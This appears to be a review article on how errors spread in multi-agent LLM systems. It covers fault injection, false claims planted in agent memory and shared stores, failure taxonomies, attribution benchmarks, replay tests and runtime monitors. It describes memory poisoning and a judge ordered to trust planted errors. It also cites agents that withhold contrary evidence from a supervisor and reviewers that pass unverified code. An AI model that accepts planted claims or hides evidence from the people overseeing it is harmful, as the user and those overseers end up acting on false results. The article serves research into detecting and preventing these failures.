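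The paper concludes that linear teams are fragile and iterative ones are resilient. With impossible plans, MetaGPT, a linear team, scored as low as 44%, while Table-Critic, an iterative one, stayed above 89% on planning faults. With unclear roles, MetaGPT scored 24% to 32% and Table-Critic 79% to 91%. Having a judge who can send work back plausibly helps, but the two teams also did different tasks, and a muddled plan may harm programming more than answering questions about a table. A fair test would add a revision loop to MetaGPT and keep the task the same.

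The evidence that a shared message pool offsets memory faults is weaker. Camel scored about 67% after losing critical information, while MetaGPT scored over 90%, and Jia and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's score to its pool. This again compares different teams on different tasks. The paper also classifies the loss of critical information as a planning fault and calls it a memory fault only in the results. The researchers could inject the two faults classified under memory only into MetaGPT, so they had no team without a pool to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues' flat team is better evidence that another source of the same information helps, because only the route of the information changed.

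MetaGPT's scores stayed above 93% with looping, duplicated and misdirected messages. Ordinary code filtered these out, so no agent had to recognise them.

### A judge with orders to trust

Blind trust usually means that an agent accepts what others say without checking it, but in MAS-FIRE it is an explicit instruction. MAS-FIRE tells Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and then plants errors in that agent's reasoning, so the judge can rescue the task only by disobeying.

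GPT-5 scored 6.3%, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. A stronger model can therefore do worse, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its stricter obedience. They report that GPT-5's judge accepted the false reasoning in about 93.68% of failed cases, but 93.68 is 100 minus its score of 6.32, so this seems to be just the failure rate. Their explanation is still plausible, and it fits Xie and colleagues' finding that claims planted in system instructions spread to every agent.

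When the researchers planted hallucinations in MetaGPT without an instruction to trust them, GPT-5 scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 23%, so the result doesn't mean that stronger models are more gullible in general. The instruction to trust blindly reduced both models to 0% in MetaGPT, so ignoring it protected DeepSeek-V3 only in the team with a judge. Developers would presumably rather remove a bad instruction than rely on a model that ignores instructions.

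### Mistakes that become experience

Some agents keep a memory between tasks. A common kind stores each finished task with the agent's solution. When a similar task comes up, software finds the closest old tasks and adds them, with their solutions, to the context as examples. If one of those solutions is wrong and the agent copies it, the memory gains a second wrong example.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this with three agents, each working alone and running on GPT-4o mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. These are their success rates under different rules for saving and deleting.

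| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| What matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new in two of the three jobs. Selective saving helped a lot when the selection was accurate. The deletion rule removed an example once the agent had used it several times with poor results on average. This improved all three agents when the scores were accurate, but made two of them worse when a model did the scoring, because the model sometimes scored good work too low and the rule then deleted useful examples.

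The best rows used the strict check, which Xiong and colleagues call human evaluation but simulated by comparing each result with the right answer. Few teams have the right answers, so the rows with a model as judge are closer to what they could expect. Deletion also saves space. A rule that deleted examples based on both poor results and infrequent use cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 examples to 248 and still raised its accuracy to 42.9%.

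Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a remembered one, the more the agent's solution resembled the old solution. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so this alone isn't evidence of copying. For a better test, they gave the driving agent the same old tasks with the correct paths instead of its own. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start. When it saved everything, or whatever a model approved, the gap between the two versions grew over time. With strict selection, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

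False entries are hard to filter out without checking them. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a memory that records Alice's graduation year as 2015 when it was given as 2012 in the conversation. The false date is as relevant, new and recent as the true one, so a filter that uses those qualities can't tell them apart. The paper proposes saving a claim only if its source supports it. That would catch the research agent's invented €420 million, but not a wrong total copied accurately from a faulty database.

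### More help and more readers

When several agents share a memory, one agent's false entry can mislead all of them. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* measured this with six agents that wrote to one store over six rounds. Another agent then answered questions using only the store. When the store held a false claim and no competing true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases with each of the four models tested. Claude Opus 5 did no better than the three small open models. The facts were fictional, so the agent could not have known that the claim was false. An agent that can search the web should do better if it checks the claims it reads.

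The most effective realistic rule admitted claims only from sources labelled as authoritative. Under this rule, 6% to 9% of answers were false, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that kept the store usable for answering questions. But this protection depended on accurate labels. When the researchers labelled a reworded false claim as an official register entry, the final agent repeated it in 70% of cases.

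Claude Opus 5 agents that read the store and wrote back to it mostly added repetition rather than new falsehoods. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading the store, the number of claims they submitted fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, but the number of false entries across 60 runs only fell from 28 to 27. The store in this test accepted every claim. Repetition could do more harm in a store that treats agreement as evidence, but the researchers did not test one.

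Shared context also helps agents repair mistakes. If the analyst's message omits the year, the writer can find it in the team's notes. According to Jia and colleagues, MetaGPT's pool let GPT-5 check doubtful claims against the original task. But it also exposes more agents to each false message. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites work by Men and colleagues in which harmful content spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories.

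Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the store also holds the true information. When the benchmark's store held one true claim and one false one, the final agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. Models differed much more in this condition, with Claude Opus 5 mentioning the false claim in 16% of cases and the Qwen model in 60%. All these cases came from scenarios in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so an unconfirmed true entry might help less. The true claim also helped less when the store held more false ones. With three or more false claims and one true one, the agent gave only a false answer in 42% of cases.

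## Annotated records of failed multi-agent runs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the first error. This is a good way to measure what an error does, but it can't show which errors agents make on their own. To find out, researchers have collected traces, which record an agent system's messages, tool calls and results in order, and labelled what went wrong. The labels describe many kinds of failure but are weak evidence about causes. A better test of a cause is to restore a failed run to an earlier point, change one step and let it continue.

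### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Experts read about 150 traces, noted what went wrong without using a predefined list of failures, grouped similar notes and revised the groups as they read more. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

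To check the definitions, annotators labelled traces separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote unclear definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators had worked on the definitions together, so outsiders might agree less.

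Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of them. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Kappa is lower because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Judging from the two figures, an annotator that always answered "absent" would be right about 85% of the time.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
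|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
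| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checks wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ends too early | 6.2% |

These are shares of all labels, not of failed runs, and one run can have several labels. An earlier version of the paper gave the groups 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and later work such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures.

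### A login that kept failing

One trace comes from a team that operates simulated phone apps. A supervisor agent assigns the work, and a separate agent handles each app.

1. The supervisor needs some contact details and tells the phone agent to log in with an email address.
2. The phone agent reads the app's documentation and learns that the username has to be a phone number.
3. It tries the email address anyway, and the login fails.
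4. It doesn't tell the supervisor what the app requires, and the supervisor doesn't ask.
5. After several more attempts, the supervisor marks the task as failed.

The false premise came from the supervisor, and the phone agent, the only agent with evidence against it, didn't report that evidence. In MAST's terms, the phone agent withheld information and acted against its own reasoning, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. If the phone agent had reported the requirement and the supervisor had still repeated its instruction, the failure would have been labeled as ignored input.

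Verification failures let errors reach the team's final output. In one case, ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program, and the reviewing agents checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. The program passed review but didn't work properly.

Withheld information, ignored input, mismatches between reasoning and action, and missing or wrong checks together make up about a third of the labels. Withheld information is surprisingly rare, given that Li and colleagues found it was the main reason groups failed on hidden-profile tasks. Those tasks deliberately split the facts among agents, which most of the tasks behind MAST did not. Also, annotators can recognise withheld information only if the trace shows that the agent had it.

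None of MAST's 14 failure modes covers an agent that adopts another agent's false claim. If the analyst in the air-purifier team divides correctly by the research agent's false figure of €420 million, an annotator can label the missed check, but no mode covers the analyst's use of the figure. The modes' shares therefore don't measure how often errors spread between agents.

### Changing the prompts and the structure

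Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems, including ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. Using GPT-4o, ChatDev's original design completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%. The rate reached 40.6% when the researchers changed the structure so that work went back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that the reviewers' points had been dealt with.

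These percentages are consistent with 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so some of the improvement could be luck. On an easier set of programming problems, ChatDev started at about 90% and gained less than two percentage points.

The second system solved school mathematics problems. A better prompt with a section on verification raised its accuracy from about 84% to 89%, with either GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A new structure, in which only a verifier agent could end the discussion, helped about as much with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4. Changes to prompts and structure can therefore help, but even the improved ChatDev failed most of the harder tasks.

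### What the counts leave open

MAST's systems and models date from 2025 or earlier, so the share of each failure mode may be quite different for current agents. Some modes also depend on how a team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's systems had a common orchestrator and workspace. That paper's taxonomy covers teams whose agents each keep a private context, and it has no counterpart for repeated steps, lost conversation history or restarted conversations, which make up about a fifth of MAST's labels.

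Counts also reflect the tasks that researchers choose. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined how harmful content reached agents in a collection of attacks. The content arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered it that way, so the first figure does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

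Labeling an error in a failed run also doesn't establish that it caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues found verification failures in many successful runs, so a missing check in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Automated judges can also disagree. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, different models gave different explanations of the same failure.

### Naming the agent and the step

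*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test containing 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Given the record of a failure, a model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They chose the labels by reading the records, without rerunning anything. Under their guidelines, they had to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, which isn't always the one that made the earliest decisive mistake. They had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

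In the original tests with GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent gave the model the whole record at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step showed the model the record one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest records, with about 90 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

Newer results are better but still far from reliable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found published step accuracies of up to 51.6%, reached by a specialised method, on the part of Who&When with short records. Always naming the first step scores 15.9% there. In *ReCast* (2026), models from 2026 that checked the record step by step found the labelled step in about 16% to 32% of cases across Who&When and a similar benchmark. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based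 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) improved on the methods it compared against by modelling how errors pass from step to step, but every method was still much better at finding the agent than the step.

The step that caused a failure is harder to identify than the agent responsible, mainly because a team has only a few agents but each may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a model can choose the wrong step and still get the agent right. When an error spreads, the step is even harder to find because the failure becomes visible long after the mistake. In the air-purifier report, the writer states the false market share, but the error began with the research agent's guess.

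More than one step may also be a defensible choice as the cause of a failure. Correcting the research agent's €420 million figure would fix the report, but so would having the analyst notice that the figure had no source and look it up. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to treating one step as the only correct answer for each failure and instead records several annotators' choices and reasons.

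High scores can also come from shortcuts that require no understanding of what went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined one set of runs in which planting the error had also removed the agent's reasoning from every later step. Choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A record of each claim's source, like the one in Xie and colleagues' defence, would let developers trace a false claim directly.

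### Replaying a run with one step changed

One way to test whether a step is decisive is to correct it and see whether the run succeeds. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this by replacing one step, keeping everything before it, and rerunning the later steps. It counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. Where it can't rerun the steps, it uses a model to predict what would have happened, which is weaker evidence.

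An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck, so *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes a control called a placebo.

1. The program restores the state just before the chosen step.
2. It replaces the agent's action with a proposed correction.
3. The same agent continues from there five times.
4. The program restores the state again, repeats the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue another five times.
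5. The score is the success rate after the correction minus the success rate after the original action.

The runs came from a simulated back office for an online shop. In one, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models proposed corrections, four of which follow.

| Correction | Successes after it | Successes after the original action | Score |
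|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (Grok 4.7) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up one order (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change a refund (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last proposal was only one step away from the best one and would have scored highly on a benchmark that gave credit for being close, but it made things worse. The agent often succeeded when it continued from its original refund, probably because it then wrote the email from scratch.

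Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra was the most likely to choose the most popular step as the one where a run went wrong, doing so on 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth at repairing them.

A successful repair doesn't always reveal the original cause. For example, replacing a wrong email with the right one fixes the run even if the agent's mistake came from something it misread 20 steps earlier. Some failures also have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that replay could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and that the share ranged from 0% to 87.4% across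 benchmarks.

Canale and Soulis tested agents that worked alone. The same method could test whether an error spread through a team, for example by changing €420 million to €310 million at the handoff and letting the analyst and writer continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe DoVer, an existing method that edits plans or messages in multi-agent systems and resumes from a saved point.

Replay works only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a model and tools that failed at random. They restored 24 saved states, and copies of the same state all behaved like one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once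 the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, but a model might react to them differently from a fixed program.

### Stepping in before a run fails

A monitor checks a run in progress and can intervene before an error spreads. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, propose measuring how much two agents' reasoning differs, since a large difference may mean that one of them is wrong. But in their experiment, the two models exchange reasoning and answer again on every question, regardless of how much their reasoning differs, so there are no false alarms to count. The closest equivalent is a correct answer that becomes wrong because of the exchange.

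Two small models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, answered 266 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. After reading Gemma's reasoning, Phi-3 corrected 37 wrong answers and changed 6 right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 83% to 95%. Gemma corrected 14 answers and changed 10 from right to wrong, and its accuracy rose from 92% to 94%. On the networking questions, Gemma changed more answers from right to wrong than it corrected.

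Most of the benefit therefore went to the weaker model, which could read a better model's reasoning. The best combined result was only seven questions better than Gemma's result alone. As with the debates, some of the gain might have come from reconsidering the question, and Sakib and Das didn't test models that reconsidered without seeing another model's reasoning.

Barbi et al. (2025) tested a monitor that watches agents as they select their next action and intervenes only when an error looks likely. This improved performance by up to 17.4% on a collaboration task, 2.5% on programming and 20% in a simulation of sharing natural resources.

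Canale and Soulis's tests of supervisor models show false alarms more clearly. A supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened, and could replace one action per run. It watched 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed, without knowing which. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. It intervened in 59 of the failing runs, which raised their success rate by 45.5 percentage points, and in 2 of the successful ones. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest supervisor. This was often because it used its one replacement early to have the agent read something, and left the later decision to the agent.

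Most of these runs were heading for failure, which wouldn't be true of a system that a company uses. Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 would fail and a supervisor intervened at Gemini's rates. It would intervene in about 48 of the failing runs and 76 of the successful ones, so most of its interventions would be unnecessary. In this experiment, unnecessary interventions did almost no harm, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. They would do much more harm with software like Maat, which stops the work when it finds a problem.

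## Teams and single agents compared across 260 configurations

To learn whether a single agent would have done better than a team that failed, researchers have to give both the same tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues made this comparison on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams did up to 81% better than single agents on financial analysis and up to 70% worse on planning, and the average difference was close to zero. The study's best-known finding is that some teams amplify errors 17-fold, but no kind of team failed anywhere near 17 times as often as a single agent.

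The first version, from December 2025, covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The April 2026 revision added two benchmarks and raised the number of configurations to 260.

### Five architectures

| Architecture | How it works | Average turns, first four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
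| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without voting or checking | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Three agents read one another's work over three rounds of debate | 26.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and combines their results | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the workers, who also send one another some messages | 44.3 |

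Kim and colleagues gave every system the same tools and task instructions and describe the compute as matched, but the match is loose. A single agent could take at most 10 steps on a task, while the three workers in a centralized team could take 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 between them. Extra steps should favour the teams, so working as a team probably hurt performance where teams lost. A single agent with more steps might have done as well as the teams where they won.

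### Why teams helped with finance and hurt planning

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% (independent) | +81% (centralized) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9% (decentralized) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +6% (decentralized) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19% (centralized) | +2% (independent) |
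| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% (independent) | −2% (hybrid) |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% (independent) | −39% (hybrid) |

The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +81%. Across the first four benchmarks, the average change was −3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.6% to +25.7%. The rows for software repair and command-line tasks are averages over nine models, and each model did only 20 tasks per benchmark. For example, GPT-5 working alone repaired 65% of the software problems, with a confidence interval from 45% to 85%.

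The traces show why the planning and finance results differed so much. In a planning trace, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. The centralized team divides this among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Only one of the three has useful work, and the team spends much of its effort on messages. The agents also can't craft in parallel, because each step changes the inventory that the next step depends on.

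In a finance trace, a single agent searches sources one at a time and covers each thinly. The team's agents investigate different sources at the same time, and the orchestrator combines their findings. The work divides naturally, since one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. This division probably also limits the damage from a mistake, because a wrong cost figure doesn't change what the revenue agent does next.

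### What the 17-fold figure means

Kim and colleagues report amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. It is natural to read the first of these as "independent teams fail 17 times as often", but Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of factor. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On the first four benchmarks, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the factor is

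(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18.

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3. The other three teams' average success rates on the same four benchmarks give ratios between 0.98 and 1.03, so these teams failed about as often as single agents. The ratio could not have reached 17, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or 1.87.

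The published figures of 4.4 to 17.2 are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the agents' traces. Section 4.4 of the paper describes sorting the tokens in agents' reasoning into those unique to one agent, those shared by several and those that contradict another agent. It also gives 95% confidence intervals of 14.3 to 20.1 for independent teams and 3.8 to 5.0 for centralized ones. But neither that section nor the appendix gives a formula for calculating the factors from the tokens, so it is unclear what increased 17-fold. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because independent teams took only 1.6 times as many turns as single agents.

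The 17.2 figure can't measure how errors spread between agents either, because agents in an independent team never read one another's work. One agent's mistake can end up in the combined output, but no other agent can base its reasoning on it.

The first version of the paper also includes a different count, in which teams with an orchestrator or a debate had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and independent teams had 4.6% more. Centralized teams were especially good at retaining information, leaving out something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams did worse on calculations, where rounding and unit conversion errors rose to 26.4% from a baseline of 20.9% to 24.1%. By this count, most teams that exchanged messages removed more errors than they added, even though all of them have trace factors well above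 1.

### How other papers use the number

In a post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and wrote that errors in independent teams "cascaded unchecked". Later papers have misattributed the amplification figures. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) write that uncoordinated teams can amplify errors by up to 17 times and centralized ones by about 4.4 times, but they credit this to Cemri and colleagues' failure taxonomy and its 1,600 traces. This wrongly suggests that annotators found the amplification in records of failed runs.

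Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, treats the 17.2 as a ratio of failure probabilities and compares it with a theorem that such a ratio can't exceed the number of agents. For example, if each of three agents has a 10% chance of spoiling the joint answer, the chance that at least one does is at most 30%. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had three agents, so a true ratio of 17.2 would contradict the theorem.

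Yu and colleagues estimate more directly how far errors spread. They measure how each agent responds to a wrong input, then combine these measurements along the team's workflow to predict the effect on the whole system.

### Does amplification predict failure?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from its properties. These include the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as the trace factor. If amplified errors were an important reason why teams fail, the trace factor should help predict success.

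In the revised regression, neither the factor (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) is statistically significant. The first version had reported that errors do more harm when there are many tools (p = 0.007), but this result was no longer significant after Kim and colleagues added the two benchmarks. The factor's interaction with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.030) is not significant after correcting for the 19 hypotheses they tested.

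The regression is also a weak test, because Kim and colleagues gave every configuration with the same architecture the same amplification factor. The factor takes only five values, so it can't show whether runs with more amplification failed more often. The two benchmarks added later don't suggest that they did. On the command-line tasks, independent teams, which had the highest factor, did best, and centralized teams, which had the lowest, did worst.

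### Efficiency and the number of tools

Efficiency does better in the regression than error amplification. Kim and colleagues define it as the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. A hybrid team that succeeds 45.2% of the time and takes 44.3 turns instead of 7.2 has an efficiency of

0.452 / (44.3 / 7.2) ≈ 0.07,

compared with 0.466 for a single agent. The interaction between efficiency and the number of tools is significant at first sight (p = 0.002). Kim and colleagues call this a tool-coordination trade-off. They argue that a team has to split its budget between its agents, which leaves each of them too little to handle a large set of tools.

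The evidence for the trade-off is thin. All configurations on a benchmark have the same tools, so the regression estimates the effect from only six benchmarks, not 260 separate cases. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value rose to 0.205. The sign of the effect is also puzzling. In a worked example in the first version, the interaction lowers a single agent's predicted score by 2.46 and a hybrid team's by only 0.39, which would make many tools a bigger problem for the single agent. Workbench has the most tools, 16, but shows only small differences between teams and single agents, while the worst losses came on PlanCraft, which has four.

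### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known practical rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They derive it from the regression. In the first version, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.063 − 0.408*P*,

leaving aside a small term for duplicated work. Here *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression becomes negative when *P* is more than 0.063/0.408, or 0.154. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%, although the average single agent already scored 46.6%, so the exact figure should be slightly higher.

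They call this their most robust finding, with a p-value of 0.004 even after allowing for the small number of benchmarks. But in their table that value is for the single agent's success rate on its own. The term that tests whether extra agents help less when the single agent performs well has a p-value of 0.105.

The results for individual models on the two added benchmarks do fit the rule. The single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and the four teams' average score was higher in six of those nine. In the other nine, where the single agent scored at least 45%, the teams' average was never higher. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because with only 20 tasks a lucky single agent will look better than the teams and an unlucky one will look worse.

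There is a simple reason why such a threshold might exist, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out as a theorem. Suppose that a round of discussion corrects 30% of the agents' wrong answers and spoils 10% of their right ones. If the agents start at 60% accuracy, they gain 12 points and lose 6, so they end at 66%. If they start at 90%, they gain 3 and lose 9, and end at 84%. The gains and losses are equal at

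0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

The same discussion therefore helps weak agents and harms strong ones. The theorem assumes both rates stay fixed, but in real teams they depend on what the agents have read and how many of them are wrong. A better way of checking answers would raise the threshold, so there is no reason to expect it to be 45% for every team.

### Choosing an architecture in advance

The revised regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it. The first version's R² was 0.513, so the formula fits less well with six benchmarks than with four.

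The formula ranks architectures better than it predicts scores. Kim and colleagues report that the architecture it ranked first was the best of the five for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from benchmarks that were also used to fit the formula. When they tried it on three newer models, it ranked the hybrid team first every time, and the hybrid team was never the best.

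### Comparing teams and single agents at equal cost

Many earlier studies compared a team with one attempt by a single agent, which isn't a fair comparison when the team makes many more model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers one debate would pay for. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers from the second round on, the debate costs as much as

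*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary call. With three agents, two rounds and an *r* of one half, this is 6 + 3 = 9. So even a small debate should have to beat a vote among nine answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent, but 53 of these no longer favoured the team when the single agent could make several attempts. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single agents with several attempts or a similar budget. Choi and colleagues' debates, for example, scored 4.5 points higher than one attempt but about 3 points lower than a vote.

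The audit's rule also applies to Kim and colleagues' results. If a single agent beats a team with no more resources than the team had, teamwork didn't help. Evidence that teamwork did help requires a team to beat a single agent that had at least as many resources. By this standard, the teams' losses on planning are stronger evidence than their gains on finance.

### Can messages only lose information?

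Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a general argument for single agents. It has three steps.

1. One agent can read the full context, *C*. A team's final agent reads only messages, *M*, that other agents wrote from *C*.
2. Whatever method the final agent uses to get from *M* to an answer, a single agent could write the same messages to itself and then use the same method. It would be right exactly as often.
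3. The single agent might also find a better method that uses something the messages left out. So the best possible single agent is at least as accurate as the best possible team.

This applies the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing data can't add information about the answer. A half-page summary can't hold more evidence about the German market than the forty web pages it summarizes.

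Tran and Kiela tested the argument by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes while it reasons. The questions required combining several facts, such as four linked facts about the world. With 100 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 29.0% accuracy over four models and two benchmarks, and debates averaged 37.0%. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and debates 38.0%. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except 100 tokens, which were too few for useful reasoning.

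Gemini models working alone showed much less reasoning than their budget allowed, while a team with the same budget produced more because it made several calls. This may explain why, on one benchmark with a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored higher in a team (66%) than alone (60%). The models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### When the argument fails

The argument applies to the best possible reader of the full context, but real models use long contexts imperfectly, as Tran and Kiela themselves point out. If an agent overlooks half of what is in forty web pages, a team in which each agent reads ten and reports the important facts may give the final agent more usable information. The theorem guarantees only that the messages hold no more information than the full pages, so they may still hold more than an overloaded agent would take in from those pages.

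The argument also assumes that the single agent has all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related result, that messages can't add information if the agents' private information is irrelevant to the answer once their shared information is known. Messages can add a lot when agents search different sources or hold different facts. This fits the gains on financial analysis, where agents gathered evidence with tools. Tran and Kiela's agents, by contrast, all started from the same question.

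But a team benefits from having different evidence only if its agents share it and use what the others share, as in the earlier hidden-profile experiments. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own hidden-profile experiment, agents that each saw part of the evidence did worse after a debate than with placebo messages, which had the wrong content, and worse than random guessing among the four options.

A third exception is a job too long for one agent to do reliably. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) contrasts Tran and Kiela's argument with the chain that made a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake, which was possible because the work was divided into tiny steps. In the paper's model, a call's chance of failing depends on how much context it has to process and how much time it has for reasoning.

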